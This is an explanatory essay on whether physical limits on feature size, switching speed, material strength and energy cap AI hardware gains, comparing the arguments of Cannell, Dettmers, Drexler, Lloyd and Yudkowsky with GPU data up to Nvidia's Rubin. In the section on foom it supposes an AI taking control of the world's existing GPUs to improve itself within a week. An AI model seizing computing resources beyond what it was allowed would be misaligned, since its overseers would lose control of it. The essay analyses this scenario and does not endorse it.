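# Do physical limits on switching speed, feature size and material strength cap how far AI hardware can improve?

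## The question and the physics it rests on

The laws of nature limit how small, fast, strong and energy-efficient the parts of a computer can be. The parts are made of atoms, so none can be thinner than an atom or carry a load that would break its chemical bonds. No switch can change state instantly. These limits matter to the debate about advanced AI because an AI might one day redesign the chips it runs on. Some writers conclude that it would gain little from doing so, because present chips are already close to the limits. Others accept the limits but find that chips could still improve by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before reaching them.

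The first of the two laws in Edge's *Drexler's Law*, by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, is that physical technology moves toward the limits of physical law. Both groups can accept this law, but they disagree about the remaining distance. The margin measures that distance as the ratio between what a limit allows and what hardware achieves today. A margin of one order of magnitude leaves room for parts ten times better, and a margin of six orders leaves room for parts a million times better.

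### Transistors, clocks and feedback loops

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. A voltage on one of its terminals, the gate, controls whether current can flow through a channel between the other two. A thin insulating layer separates the gate from the channel. CMOS, the silicon technology used in nearly all chips today, combines transistors that conduct when their gate voltage is high with transistors that conduct when it is low. Designers arrange the two kinds so that, once a circuit has settled, one or the other always blocks the path from the power supply to ground. Apart from some leakage, current therefore flows mainly during switching. A few transistors make a logic gate, which computes a simple function such as whether both inputs are 1.

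Feature size describes how fine a chip's structures are. *Fundamental Limits to Moore's Law* (Kumar, 2015) applies the term to dimensions such as the thickness of the gate insulator, the length of the channel and the distance between neighbouring wires. These are physical lengths, but the "2 nm" in the name of a manufacturing process is a marketing label, and no part of the chip has to measure two nanometres (billionths of a metre).

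Signals pass through long chains of logic gates, and some chains take longer than others. Most chips therefore keep time with a clock, a regular electrical pulse, and each clock cycle has to last until the slowest chain has settled. One cycle contains many switching times in a row (a switching time is how long one switch takes to change state), plus the time signals spend in the wires. Clock rates rose for decades, then stopped in 2004, according to an article on Moore's law and AI in the magazine Asterisk. Kumar puts the plateau at about 3 GHz, or three billion cycles per second. Individual transistors can switch faster than this, but heat also limits clock rates. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) recounts that Intel cancelled a 4 GHz processor in 2004 because its heat called for awkward cooling.

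An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which an AI that is good at AI research builds a better AI, which is then even better at the research. The imagined end point is usually a superintelligent system, one that surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including chip design. The loop can run through software, with better training methods, or through hardware, with better chips. It cannot run forever, and 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes doubling that continues until it nears some other limit. Sceptics expect the limit to come early. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* compares the loop to smartphone sales, which grew explosively until the market saturated around 2015, and names the manufacturing process as the factor that holds back chips. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* puts computing power first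 in its list of limits that AI will meet "quite soon".

### The argument in steps

The argument from physical limits adds a reason why the hardware branch of the loop should be short:

1. The parts of present AI hardware are close to the physical limits on size, speed and strength.
2. An AI's further gains depend on improving those parts.
3. So self-improvement through hardware soon stops.

Step 1 combines two separate claims. The first is that a limit exists, which follows from the atomic structure of matter and which hardly anyone disputes. The second is that present hardware is near the limit, which has to be measured and may be true for some quantities but not others. For example, a chip may contain an insulating layer only a few atoms thick and still use far more energy per operation than the physical minimum. A limit may also cover only some kinds of hardware, since a bound on silicon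 transistors does not apply to a switch that works on another principle.

Step 2 holds only if there is no other way to get more out of the hardware. Asterisk breaks down the computing that goes into an AI model as the product of four factors: the length of the training run, the number of processor cores, the peak speed of each core, and the fraction of the time the cores are busy. Better parts mainly raise the peak speed. Asterisk puts the busy fraction at 30 to 75 percent, so keeping the cores busy all the time would increase computing by at most about a factor of three. The number of cores has no such ceiling. Step 2 also assumes that better algorithms cannot get much more ability from the same amount of computing.

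Step 3 depends almost entirely on what "soon" means, since a loop could stop after a twofold gain or a millionfold one. Even an explosion that runs into constraints can be large. 80,000 Hours cites a March 2025 estimate by Tom Davidson, of the research institute Forethought, that such a loop would most likely produce three years of AI progress in a single year. The conclusion also covers only hardware and doesn't address the software branch.

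### One bond, three limits

To a good approximation, the scale of the chemical bond fixes the limits on size, speed and strength. Carbon is the natural test case because, according to MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World*, light atoms with many strong bonds make the best structural material, and diamond, which is pure carbon, is the stiffest material around. Some bonds, such as the one between carbon and hydrogen, are individually stronger than those in diamond, but a hydrogen atom normally forms only one bond and so cannot build a framework.

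An ordinary carbon–carbon bond is about 0.15 nm long and takes about 3.6 electronvolts to break (an electronvolt, eV, is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules). Its stiffness, the force needed per unit of stretch, is about 450 newtons per metre. *Exceptionally Long Covalent CC Bonds* (Delgado, Humason and colleagues, 2021) gives a typical length of 0.154 nm and a stiffness of about 420 newtons per metre from a quantum-chemical calculation for ethane, the simplest molecule with such a bond.

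**Size.** A layer one atom thick takes up about one bond length, which is roughly 0.15 nm in solid carbon and 0.24 nm in silicon, so 0.2 nm is a fair round figure for the smallest possible width of any part. Problems begin at much larger widths. One missing atom in a layer ten atoms thick changes the layer's electrical properties by ten percent or more, according to *Computer scientist reviews frontier technologies to determine fundamental limits of computer scaling* (2014), the US National Science Foundation's summary of Markov's review.

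**Speed.** Two bonded atoms behave much like two weights on a spring. The rate at which they vibrate is

f = (1/2π) √(k/μ),

where k is the stiffness of the bond and μ is the reduced mass, which for two equal atoms is half the mass of one. OpenMOPAC's *Calculation of Vibrational Frequencies* has the same formula in the units that chemists prefer. For two carbon atoms μ is 1.0 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms, and with k at 450 newtons per metre the rate is about 3 × 10¹³ vibrations per second. One vibration lasts some 30 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), and about ten thousand of them fit into one cycle of a 3 GHz clock. That ratio overstates the margin for switches, because a clock cycle contains many switching times.

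A material's theoretical strength is the stress at which a flawless sample breaks because its bonds give way. We can estimate it from the bond energy. Pulling two atoms apart takes 3.6 eV (5.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules) of work over roughly one bond length. Work is force times distance and volume is area times distance, so work divided by volume is force per area, or stress. Dividing the bond energy by the volume of a cube 0.15 nm on a side, 3.4 × 10⁻³⁰ cubic metres, gives about 170 gigapascals. The method is crude, so the estimate is better stated as "of order 100 gigapascals". Everyday materials have flaws and break at far lower stresses.

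A different material would not change these numbers much. In *Speed of sound from fundamental physical constants*, Trachenko, Monserrat and colleagues (2020) trace the scale of the bond to the charge and mass of the electron and Planck's constant. These constants fix the Bohr radius (0.053 nm), which sets the spacing of atoms, and the Rydberg energy (13.6 eV), which sets the scale of bond energies. For most strongly bonded solids, the resistance to compression equals the bond energy divided by the cube of the atomic spacing, times a factor between 1 and 4. Resistance to compression is a measure of stiffness, not strength, but strength also depends on bond energy divided by volume. Trachenko and colleagues also estimated the speed of sound in 36 solid elements from the Rydberg energy and the mass of the atom alone, and their estimates were between 0.6 and 2.4 times the measured values. Estimates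 of this kind are good to a factor of two or three, which is enough when the dispute is over factors of a thousand or a million.

Lighter atoms vibrate faster, and hydrogen is the lightest, so there is an upper limit on vibration frequency across all materials. *Upper bounds on the highest phonon frequency and superconducting temperature from fundamental physical constants* (Trachenko, Monserrat and colleagues, 2024) uses this reasoning to derive a maximum of about 8 × 10¹³ vibrations per second, compared with roughly 5 × 10¹³ in diamond. The bound is approximate, and atoms inside a hydrogen molecule exceed it by a factor of nearly two. Still, replacing diamond with any other solid could do little more than double the vibration frequency.

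Transistors, however, work by moving electrons, which are far lighter than atoms. In the derivation by Trachenko and colleagues, the energy of an atomic vibration is the bond energy multiplied by the square root of the ratio of the electron's mass to the atom's. A carbon atom has the mass of about 22,000 electrons, so electrons bound at the same energy scale can respond on the order of a hundred times faster than the atoms can. The figure of 3 × 10¹³ per second is therefore an upper limit for mechanical parts but only a reference point for electronic ones.

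### The Landauer limit

The limit on energy depends on temperature, not on bonds. Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, trace the question to 1948 lectures in which John von Neumann asked whether a computer at a given temperature must give off heat. Rolf Landauer answered it in 1961. Erasing a bit turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into one. This lowers the entropy of the memory by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much, so they must absorb heat Q ≥ kT ln 2, where T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or 0.018 eV, about one two-hundredth of the energy of a carbon–carbon bond. An experiment in 2012 confirmed the principle, as Markov notes. The limit applies to irreversible computing,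 which erases information. Reversible computing, in which every step can be undone, can in principle release far less heat. Reliable switching takes more energy than the minimum.

Kumar uses the Landauer limit to estimate the shortest switching time and smallest size of an electronic switch. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle ties the energy of a process to its duration, and a switch that uses only the Landauer energy needs at least 40 femtoseconds, close to the period of the carbon bond. The position and momentum version of the principle gives a width of 1.5 nm, about ten bond lengths. Neither figure is an absolute limit, because both formulas allow a faster and smaller switch that uses more energy and produces more heat.

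### Loose limits and tight ones

Markov, a computer scientist then at the University of Michigan, distinguishes loose limits, which are real but too far beyond current practice to affect it, from tight limits, which obstruct it. He cites two loose limits that physicists derived from basic constants. One would allow Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, to continue for 150 years, and the other for 600. The chip industry forecast at the time that it would continue for 10 to 20 years.

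Tight limits are rarer. Markov's main example is a 1988 theorem by David Fisher about parallel computing. Processors take up room and signals travel at a finite speed, so adding processors increases the distance signals must travel. Suppose a calculation takes T steps on one processor. It still needs at least on the order of the cube root of T steps when spread over any number of processors on a flat surface, or the fourth root of T in a three-dimensional block. A trillion-step calculation would therefore need about 10,000 steps on the flat surface and 1,000 in the block, ignoring constant factors.

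Some limits that look strict depend on an assumption that engineers can drop. Chipmakers print circuits with light, and a standard formula for the blurring of light implies that a laser with a wavelength of 193 nm cannot print features much below 70 nm. The formula holds for a single focused spot, but manufacturers used such lasers for the process generations from 45 nm down to 22 nm by distorting the stencil so that the blurred image came out in the right shape.

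Markov also adopts a ranking of limits from earlier work by the engineer James Meindl and others. It runs from laws that bind every computer down to the problems of a complete system:

| Level | Examples | What could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental | Speed of light, Landauer limit | Nothing known, though reversible computing avoids the Landauer cost |
| Material | Atomic spacing, heat flow, conductivity | A different material, within the range that chemical bonds allow |
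| Device | Leakage through the gate insulator | A different kind of switch |
| Circuit | Delay in the wires, power density, cooling | A different layout, or stacked layers |
| System | Synchronization, parallelism, cost | A different architecture or different software |

Atomic spacing and the other bond-scale limits belong to the material level. They apply to anything made of ordinary matter, whether or not it is CMOS. A limit can be fundamental without being close to what present chips achieve. The Landauer limit and the speed of light are both fundamental, but present chips operate far above the Landauer limit, while the speed of light already constrains them. In one cycle of a 5 GHz clock, light travels 6 centimetres, which Markov describes as close to the size of a chip. Signals in real wires are slower and cannot cross the whole chip in one cycle.

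## The view that AI hardware is already near its ceiling

Jacob Cannell and Tim Dettmers have made the fullest case that present chips are close to the limit. Cannell, an engineer with a background in chip programming and neuroscience, compares chips with the human brain and the limits set by thermodynamics. Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, looks at what each new generation of chips has added. Both write about GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips that do most AI work because they perform many simple calculations in parallel.

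### The brain as a yardstick

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell (2022) asks how far the brain is from the best computer that engineers could build in practice. The answer matters because people usually define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the brain. If the brain used a million times more energy than necessary, hardware could improve by about six orders of magnitude after AI matched it. Cannell equates this with perhaps two decades of ordinary progress, which an intelligence explosion could compress into a much shorter "hard takeoff". If the brain is already near the limit, chips will have used up most of their room for improvement by the time they match it, and the takeoff has to be slower.

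Cannell concludes that the brain is near the physical limit on energy efficiency, partly by comparing it with a GPU. He estimates that a 2021 GPU uses about 100 times the minimum energy for reliable switching, which is itself well above the Landauer limit. Even an ideal chip would use energy in its wires, so he thinks the practical gap is closer to 10 times. He also estimates that a GPU does about as many operations per second as a brain, but on 300 watts instead of 10. By these estimates, the brain is about 30 times more efficient than the GPU, which is itself only 10 to 100 times from the limit.

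The comparison with the brain is less certain because it depends on how many arithmetic operations one signal at a synapse (a junction between nerve cells) is equivalent to. Cannell estimates from one to nearly ten.

The brain looks inefficient in speed, since neurons fire at most about a thousand times per second and a chip's clock is about a million times faster. Cannell's explanation is that a brain with the same parts running a million times faster would need about a million times the power, so the brain evolved to use its 10 watts on a very large, slow memory. He infers that no AI on conventional hardware could think much faster than an artificial brain on the same hardware at the same clock rate. Such an AI could still think much faster than a person.

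Cannell restricts his argument to conventional, irreversible computers. In a footnote he grants that a reversible or quantum computer could use far less energy, but he expects AGI to arrive on conventional chips long before anyone builds such a machine at the scale of a brain. His ceiling therefore applies to the hardware in use when AI matches the brain, but not to a later system that has worked out how to build reversible or quantum computers.

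Readers of the essay objected that AI can match the brain's abilities without matching its efficiency. One noted that planes fly much faster than birds by burning cheap fuel, even though birds fly a long way per calorie. Another pointed out that people will readily run a brain-like program on banks of GPUs that draw hundreds of kilowatts, and can then improve it with better code, longer training or more chips. Cannell agreed that the cost of electricity would probably not hold back early AGI. He estimated that 1,000 GPUs could run 1,000 brain-sized agents at about 1 kilowatt each, and that better software and more brain-like chips should eventually bring that down to about 10 watts. So even on his account, efficiency could still improve a hundredfold after AI had matched the brain's abilities, which is far less than a factor of a million but would allow a hundred times as many agents on the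 same power supply.

### Why hardware cannot take off in a week

Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, applies the same reasoning to "foom", the idea that an AI could become orders of magnitude more intelligent within days or hours. He argues that the brain can be far from the thermodynamic limit on efficiency and still be close to the Pareto frontier, where a design can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. He is responding to the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who holds that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. A fully reversible computer might reach the efficiency Yudkowsky has in mind, but Cannell expects it to be larger, slower or more error-prone.

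Young technologies start far from physical limits and can improve in every respect at once. Cannell regards Moore's law as the standard example and thinks the best CMOS chips are now approaching those limits.

His case against a sudden takeoff through hardware rests mainly on timing. New GPUs take months or years to arrive, and he dismisses nanotechnology as a shortcut, so an AI that wanted to improve quickly could only take over existing chips. In 2023 he put the world's stock of high-end GPUs at under a million, enough for about 10²⁶ operations a day. He estimated that training one human-level model takes between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, and he assumed that each further level of ability needs about ten times more. At the upper end of that range, an AI that controlled all of those GPUs could not quite get one level past human in a week.

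The stock of chips has since outgrown this estimate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the largest known data centre at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s (the H100 was Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023), so one site now has more capacity than Cannell estimated for the whole world. The limit on a week's progress is therefore looser, although new chips still take time to make. Of the four developments Cannell listed that would make foom more plausible, only a faster Moore's law concerns the quality of the chips. The others are human-level AI that needs little computing, better methods of training across scattered computers, and a larger rental market for GPUs.

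### Features that designers can add only once

Dettmers (2025) goes further than Cannell in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, arguing that GPUs have already stopped improving in any way that matters. He starts from the principle that computation is physical and that chips have to move data as well as calculate. He adds that steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources, because most new ideas in a mature field only refine old ones. For years GPUs also improved exponentially, which offset the growing need for resources and gave AI developers steady progress at roughly steady cost. Dettmers thinks this ended around 2018, when GPUs "maxed out in performance per cost".

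Later GPUs were much faster, but Dettmers attributes the gains to a series of one-off features. One was the tensor core, a circuit that multiplies whole blocks of numbers at once, the main calculation in a neural network. Another was high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Most of the others were number formats, as chips went from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and then 4-bit ones, which are less exact but take up less memory and need smaller circuits.

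The argument is clearest for number formats. Going from 16 bits to 4 takes two halvings, and a number needs at least one bit, so only two more halvings are possible. Dettmers expects no gain from those. Citing his own research on which formats work best, he concludes that any further change will save memory but reduce speed, or the reverse. The remaining improvements he considers possible are faster memory, cheaper ways to package several small chips as one, and better arrangement of whole racks of GPUs. He expected the rack-level gains to run out in 2026 or 2027. Without better chips, bigger models need exponentially more money, and in December 2025 he expected this kind of scaling to last one or perhaps two more years.

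He thinks a superintelligent system would do little to change this. He grants that it could fill gaps in existing technology, but says it could not speed up the manufacture and testing of new memory. He also considers the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, already close to a physical optimum. Dan Fu of the University of California, San Diego, who debated him on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026), thinks present chips still have a great deal of unused performance.

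### What a dollar buys

Dettmers's claim about 2018 concerns performance per cost, so it can be checked against sales and price data. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips rose by about 49 percent a year after inflation from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. At 49 percent a year, it doubles every 1.7 years. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100, from 2016, but has about 200 times the performance, which makes it about 37 times as cost-effective.

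For these figures, Epoch multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as wide therefore gets the same score as before. Without this adjustment, the gains could come entirely from using narrower numbers.

The comparison with the P100 does overstate the trend since 2018, because it starts two years earlier and includes the arrival of tensor cores in 2017. On a cost-effectiveness scale based on Epoch's data, where the H100 at its 2025 price scores 1, the A100 of 2020 scores about 0.64 and the GB300 scores 2.33. The P100 would score about 0.06. Cost-effectiveness therefore rose about tenfold from 2016 to 2020 and a little under fourfold from 2020 to 2025, a slowdown from nearly 80 percent a year to about 30 percent. The 49 percent figure is higher because it follows what buyers chose, and they switched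 quickly to the new Blackwell generation (the GB200 and GB300) after mid-2024. For the year and a half before that, growth by that measure was only about 6 percent a year.

So progress has slowed, but it did not stop in 2018. The GB200 scores about 1.75, which is 2.7 times the A100's score. Lower-precision number formats explain none of that gain, because the GB200 gets the same score at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* also holds the number format fixed and finds that the 16-bit performance of AI chips grew by 36 percent a year. It measures speed per chip, not per dollar, and attributes the growth to rising transistor counts and better manufacturing as well as specialised design.

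Prices are also an unreliable measure of how close hardware is to its physical limits. Nvidia's gross margin was about 75% in the quarter before it began shipping its newest chips in volume, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). If Nvidia sold at cost, a dollar would buy about four times as much computing from the same chips. Google's TPU v6e scores 5.9 on Epoch's scale, partly because Epoch uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners instead of a market price. Demand can also raise the price of older hardware. Observer reports that customers renewing rentals of Nvidia's older Hopper chips in 2026 agreed to pay up to twice the original rate, although newer and better chips were on sale.

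### The chips of 2026

Epoch's series ends in 2025, just after Dettmers published his essay. The first real test of his forecast is Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, which reached customers in 2026. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) compares Rubin with the GB200, and Nvidia publishes the final specifications. The speeds below are in quadrillions of operations per second for one GPU.

| Number format | GB200 | Rubin | Increase |
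|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.5 | 4 | 1.6 times |
| 8-bit | 5 | 17.5 | 3.5 times |
| 4-bit | 10 | 35 | 3.5 times |

The 16-bit row fits Dettmers's view well. Rubin has 60 percent more transistors than its predecessor and is 60 percent faster at 16 bits, so performance per transistor has not improved. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* cites estimates by the bank Morgan Stanley that put a Rubin GPU at $55,000, 57 percent more than the Blackwell chip it replaces. The 16-bit performance per dollar spent on GPUs is therefore about the same as it was a year earlier.

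The other rows do not fit. Rubin has no format narrower than 4 bits, so its gains there cannot come from halving the width again. Chu and colleagues explain that Nvidia fitted 40 percent more processing blocks, raised the clock rate by 25 percent and doubled the width of the tensor cores for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, which together give a 3.5-fold gain. Memory bandwidth also rose about 2.4 times. Dettmers lists tensor cores and high-bandwidth memory as one-off features, but Nvidia improved both again. The flat result at 16 bits is partly a choice, because Nvidia expects most AI work to move to narrower numbers and left the 16-bit width of the tensor cores unchanged.

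Epoch's measure, speed times width, is also less neutral between number formats for Rubin, which scores 64 at 16 bits but 140 at 8 or 4 bits. The GB300 has a milder version of this problem because Nvidia had already raised its 4-bit speed by half, giving it a score of 60 at that width. Rubin's 4-bit score is 2.3 times the GB300's and its price is 1.57 times as high, so its performance per dollar is about 50 percent better. That is close to one year's improvement on Epoch's trend, but it applies only to work that can tolerate 4-bit numbers.

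Peak speed is a poor guide to how quickly a model trains. MLPerf, an industry benchmark, measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. Training DeepSeek-V3 on 1,024 GPUs took 8.03 minutes with GB300s and 4.14 minutes with Rubin, a speedup of 1.9 times, according to Trading Center's *Nvidia Vera Rubin, da 16 a circa 4 minuti su DeepSeek*. The cloud company CoreWeave found that Rubin was 2.7 times as fast as the older GB200 on DeepSeek-V3 and 1.9 times as fast on a much smaller model.

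Morgan Stanley estimates that a complete Rubin rack costs about $7.8 million, compared with $4 million for a GB300 rack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%*. The price has nearly doubled along with the training speed, so a dollar of hardware buys about as much training as before. Much of the increase comes from a surge in memory prices. Memory now accounts for about $2 million of the rack's price. Excluding memory, the price rose by about 60 percent.

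Rubin improves on earlier hardware more for answering users' queries than for training, because answering queries depends heavily on memory bandwidth and on the links between GPUs. Nvidia advertises that Rubin runs one large model at one-tenth of the GB200's cost per token (a word or part of a word). The research firm SemiAnalysis makes a more modest estimate, that Rubin earns 39 percent more revenue than the best GB300 configuration from the same power supply, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Rises Premarket*. These figures do not yet contradict Dettmers, because he allowed for gains from better racks until 2026 or 2027.

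Software results from the same benchmark round count against his claim that little remains to optimise. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that Nvidia's training speed rose by 20 to 85 percent on unchanged hardware, depending on the model, and that AI coding agents now help tune the low-level programs that run on the chips. AI can therefore already get more out of existing GPUs, regardless of the limits on making better ones.

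Dettmers's argument is strongest on spending. Epoch finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold per year, so the computing obtained per dollar has grown about 1.4-fold per year. Higher spending therefore accounts for nearly four-fifths of the growth in computing, measured in orders of magnitude, and it cannot keep rising at that rate for long. But neither a limit on budgets nor flat performance per dollar would show that chips had come close to their physical limits.

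## The view that the ceiling is far away

Dettmers extrapolates from recent chips, while Eric Drexler starts from what physics allows. Drexler accepts that limits exist but concludes that present machines are very far from them.

### Drexler's argument

Drexler's first law is that technology moves toward the limits of physical law, but this doesn't establish how far away those limits are. His second law, as worded on Edge, is that a technology approaching those limits "must build with atomic precision", which means putting each atom in a chosen place. No factory can do that for whole devices, so if the second law is right, present machines cannot be close to the limits.

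Edge gives no argument for the law, but the behaviour of materials supports it. Flaws weaken everyday materials and make very thin layers unreliable, so manufacturers who cannot prevent flaws have to make parts thicker, wider or slower than perfect parts would need to be. This reasoning applies better to whole machines than to single dimensions, because chipmakers already grow insulating layers a few atoms thick without choosing where each atom goes. The law also does not specify how large the margin is.

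Drexler gets his numbers from a method he calls exploratory engineering. *My Critique Of Drexler*, by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes Drexler's description of the method as exploring "the timeless implications of known physical law". Its model is the work of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed, long before anyone could build one, that a rocket could leave the Earth. Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) applies the method to machines with atomically placed parts, including mechanical computers.

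Drexler and his co-authors devote a chapter of their popular book *Unbounding the Future* to what nanotechnology cannot do. They think people often mistake the limits of their own technology for the limits of the possible, as experts did when they dismissed heavier-than-air flight and then flight to the Moon. They do expect some limits to be exactly where scientists now place them. Nanotechnology will not change the charge of the electron, Planck's constant or the radius of the hydrogen atom, which set the scale of chemical bonds. They consider it a good bet that nobody will ever make a cable twice as strong as diamond. So Drexler accepts the limits that chemical bonds place on size, speed and strength, and disputes only that present machines are near them.

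### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

The highest ceiling comes from *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, in which the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd asks how fast a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre could run if only the laws of physics constrained it.

The answer rests on a link between energy and speed. To flip a bit, a physical system has to pass from one state to another that a measurement can reliably tell apart from the first. Take a quantum bit whose 0 and 1 are both equal mixtures of a state with zero energy and a state with energy 2E. The two mixtures differ only in the sign of the high-energy part, and both have an average energy of E. As time passes, the high-energy part oscillates relative to the other at a rate proportional to the energy difference. Its sign reverses, and the bit flips, after a time

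t = πħ/2E,

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that no system with average energy E can make such a change faster. The maximum rate is therefore

1/t = 2E/πħ.

Lloyd gives his laptop all the energy in a kilogram of matter, which by E = mc² is 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules. The formula then gives a maximum of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. This total doesn't depend on the computer's design, because doubling the number of logic gates halves the energy and speed of each one. Even a kilogram collapsed into a black hole would have the same maximum rate, with fewer bits that each flip more often.

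Memory has a separate bound. A system with W distinguishable states can store log₂ W bits, and its entropy S is k ln W, so its capacity is S/(k ln 2). Entropy is highest when the whole kilogram has turned into radiation. In a litre, that radiation would have a temperature of about 590 million kelvin and an entropy of 2.0 × 10⁸ joules per kelvin, enough for 2.1 × 10³¹ bits. Laptops at the time held about 10¹⁰ bits.

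These numbers are far too high to guide engineering. Nearly all of a real computer's energy is in the mass of its particles, and releasing it would amount to a thermonuclear explosion. Lloyd's laptop would also have to correct its errors and get rid of the resulting heat. He calculates that it would overheat unless it made fewer than one error in ten billion operations. Even at that error rate, it would give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun.

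Nvidia's Rubin performs 4 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. If each counts as roughly ten thousand elementary logic operations, a kilogram of such hardware is still about 31 orders of magnitude below Lloyd's ceiling. Any chip that anyone might design would fall far below this ceiling, so it is no help in choosing between designs or predicting when progress will slow.

The formula is sound, and small systems already reach the limit it gives. In some quantum computers, a single atomic nucleus stores a bit and flips as fast as its energy of interaction with a magnetic field allows. The limit for a whole computer is loose because it is calculated as if all of the computer's mass could serve as usable energy.

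### A ceiling for solid matter

A computer that must stay solid can use only a few electronvolts per atom, because more would break its bonds. Lloyd's formula gives about 10¹⁵ operations per second for one electronvolt. A kilogram of ordinary matter contains about 10²⁵ atoms, so if each stores one bit, the ceiling is about 10⁴⁰ operations per second, which matches Lloyd's figure. Compared with the ultimate laptop, speed drops by ten orders of magnitude and memory by only six, so Lloyd expects engineers to get closer to the memory limit than to the speed limit.

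Even this ceiling does not account for heat. If every operation erased one bit at room temperature, 10⁴⁰ operations per second would release about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts of heat, more than 150 times the power of the sunlight reaching Earth. A one-kilogram device with a kilowatt of cooling could erase at most 3 × 10²³ bits per second.

| Assumption about the kilogram | Maximum operations per second |
|---|---|
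| All of its mass becomes usable energy | 5 × 10⁵⁰ |
| It stays solid, with one bit per atom, and heat is no obstacle | 10⁴⁰ |
| It stays solid, erases one bit per operation and has 1 kilowatt of cooling | 3 × 10²³ |

The last row is the relevant one for conventional chips. Only reversible computing could use the sixteen orders of magnitude between that row and the one above it.

Communication would also slow a solid block that stored a bit in every atom. Light takes about a third of a nanosecond to cross ten centimetres, so a bit flipping 10¹⁵ times per second would flip about 300,000 times before a signal arrived from the far side. The block would therefore suit only work that divides into many nearly independent parts. Getting data in and out would be even harder, since reading 10²³ bits one at a time at 10¹² bits per second would take thousands of years.

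### Yudkowsky's six orders of magnitude

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the ceiling is far above the human brain in a December 2008 blog debate with Hanson, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Neurons, he wrote, run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors and send signals at less than a millionth of the speed of light. Each synaptic operation gives off about a million times the thermodynamic minimum heat for a one-bit operation. He concluded that physics should allow a brain to run a million times faster without being smaller or colder, and without reversible or quantum computing.

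The figure of half a million that Cannell disputes comes from a 2021 passage by Yudkowsky, quoted in Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*. Yudkowsky attributed it to the thousands of ions that a nerve fibre has to pump in and out of each stretch of its length before it can fire again. He contrasted this with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's energy carrier. It may be close to 100 percent efficient, but evolution has had more than 1.5 billion years to refine it, whereas large brains are recent.

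An older estimate gives a similar ratio. According to *Energetics of the brain and AI*, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle calculated in 1989 that a nerve impulse uses 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules each time it jumps from one gap in the fibre's insulation to the next. He assumed that there are about as many of these jumps as synaptic operations. By this estimate, the brain uses about 1.7 million times the Landauer limit for one bit on each synaptic operation.

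That comparison treats a synaptic operation as equivalent to erasing a single bit. Cannell objects that a synapse does something closer to a multiplication, using a continuously varying signal, and he puts the minimum for that at about 6,000 electronvolts. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a 2023 reply to Cannell, argues that nothing in physics requires an analog signal. A digital circuit that multiplied two 8-bit numbers and then discarded them would have to erase 16 bits, at a minimum cost of about 0.3 electronvolts. Merkle's figure is equal to about 31,000 electronvolts, so the brain's apparent waste depends on which minimum one uses:

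| Assumed equivalent of a synaptic operation | Minimum energy (eV) | Brain's energy use relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit | 0.018 | 1.7 million times |
| Digital 8-bit multiplication | 0.3 | 100,000 times |
| Analog multiplication, on Cannell's estimate | 6,000 | 5 times |

Cannell rejects the middle row because it leaves out the wiring and internal steps of any multiplier that engineers could build. The reply is that thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Ordinary electronic wires do lose energy, but optical links and superconductors can avoid most or all of that loss, and someone might invent a third way. If none of these proves practical, the brain could still be near the best that anyone can build, but because of engineering limits rather than thermodynamic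 ones.

Cannell accepted part of this criticism and agreed that he should speak of limits on "conventional computation". That does not settle his dispute with Yudkowsky, whose 2008 claim also concerned conventional computers. Yudkowsky's ratio is about right as a comparison with the energy needed to erase one bit. But his conclusion that a brain could run a million times faster on the same power also requires that whatever replaced a synapse do all of the synapse's work with about that much energy.

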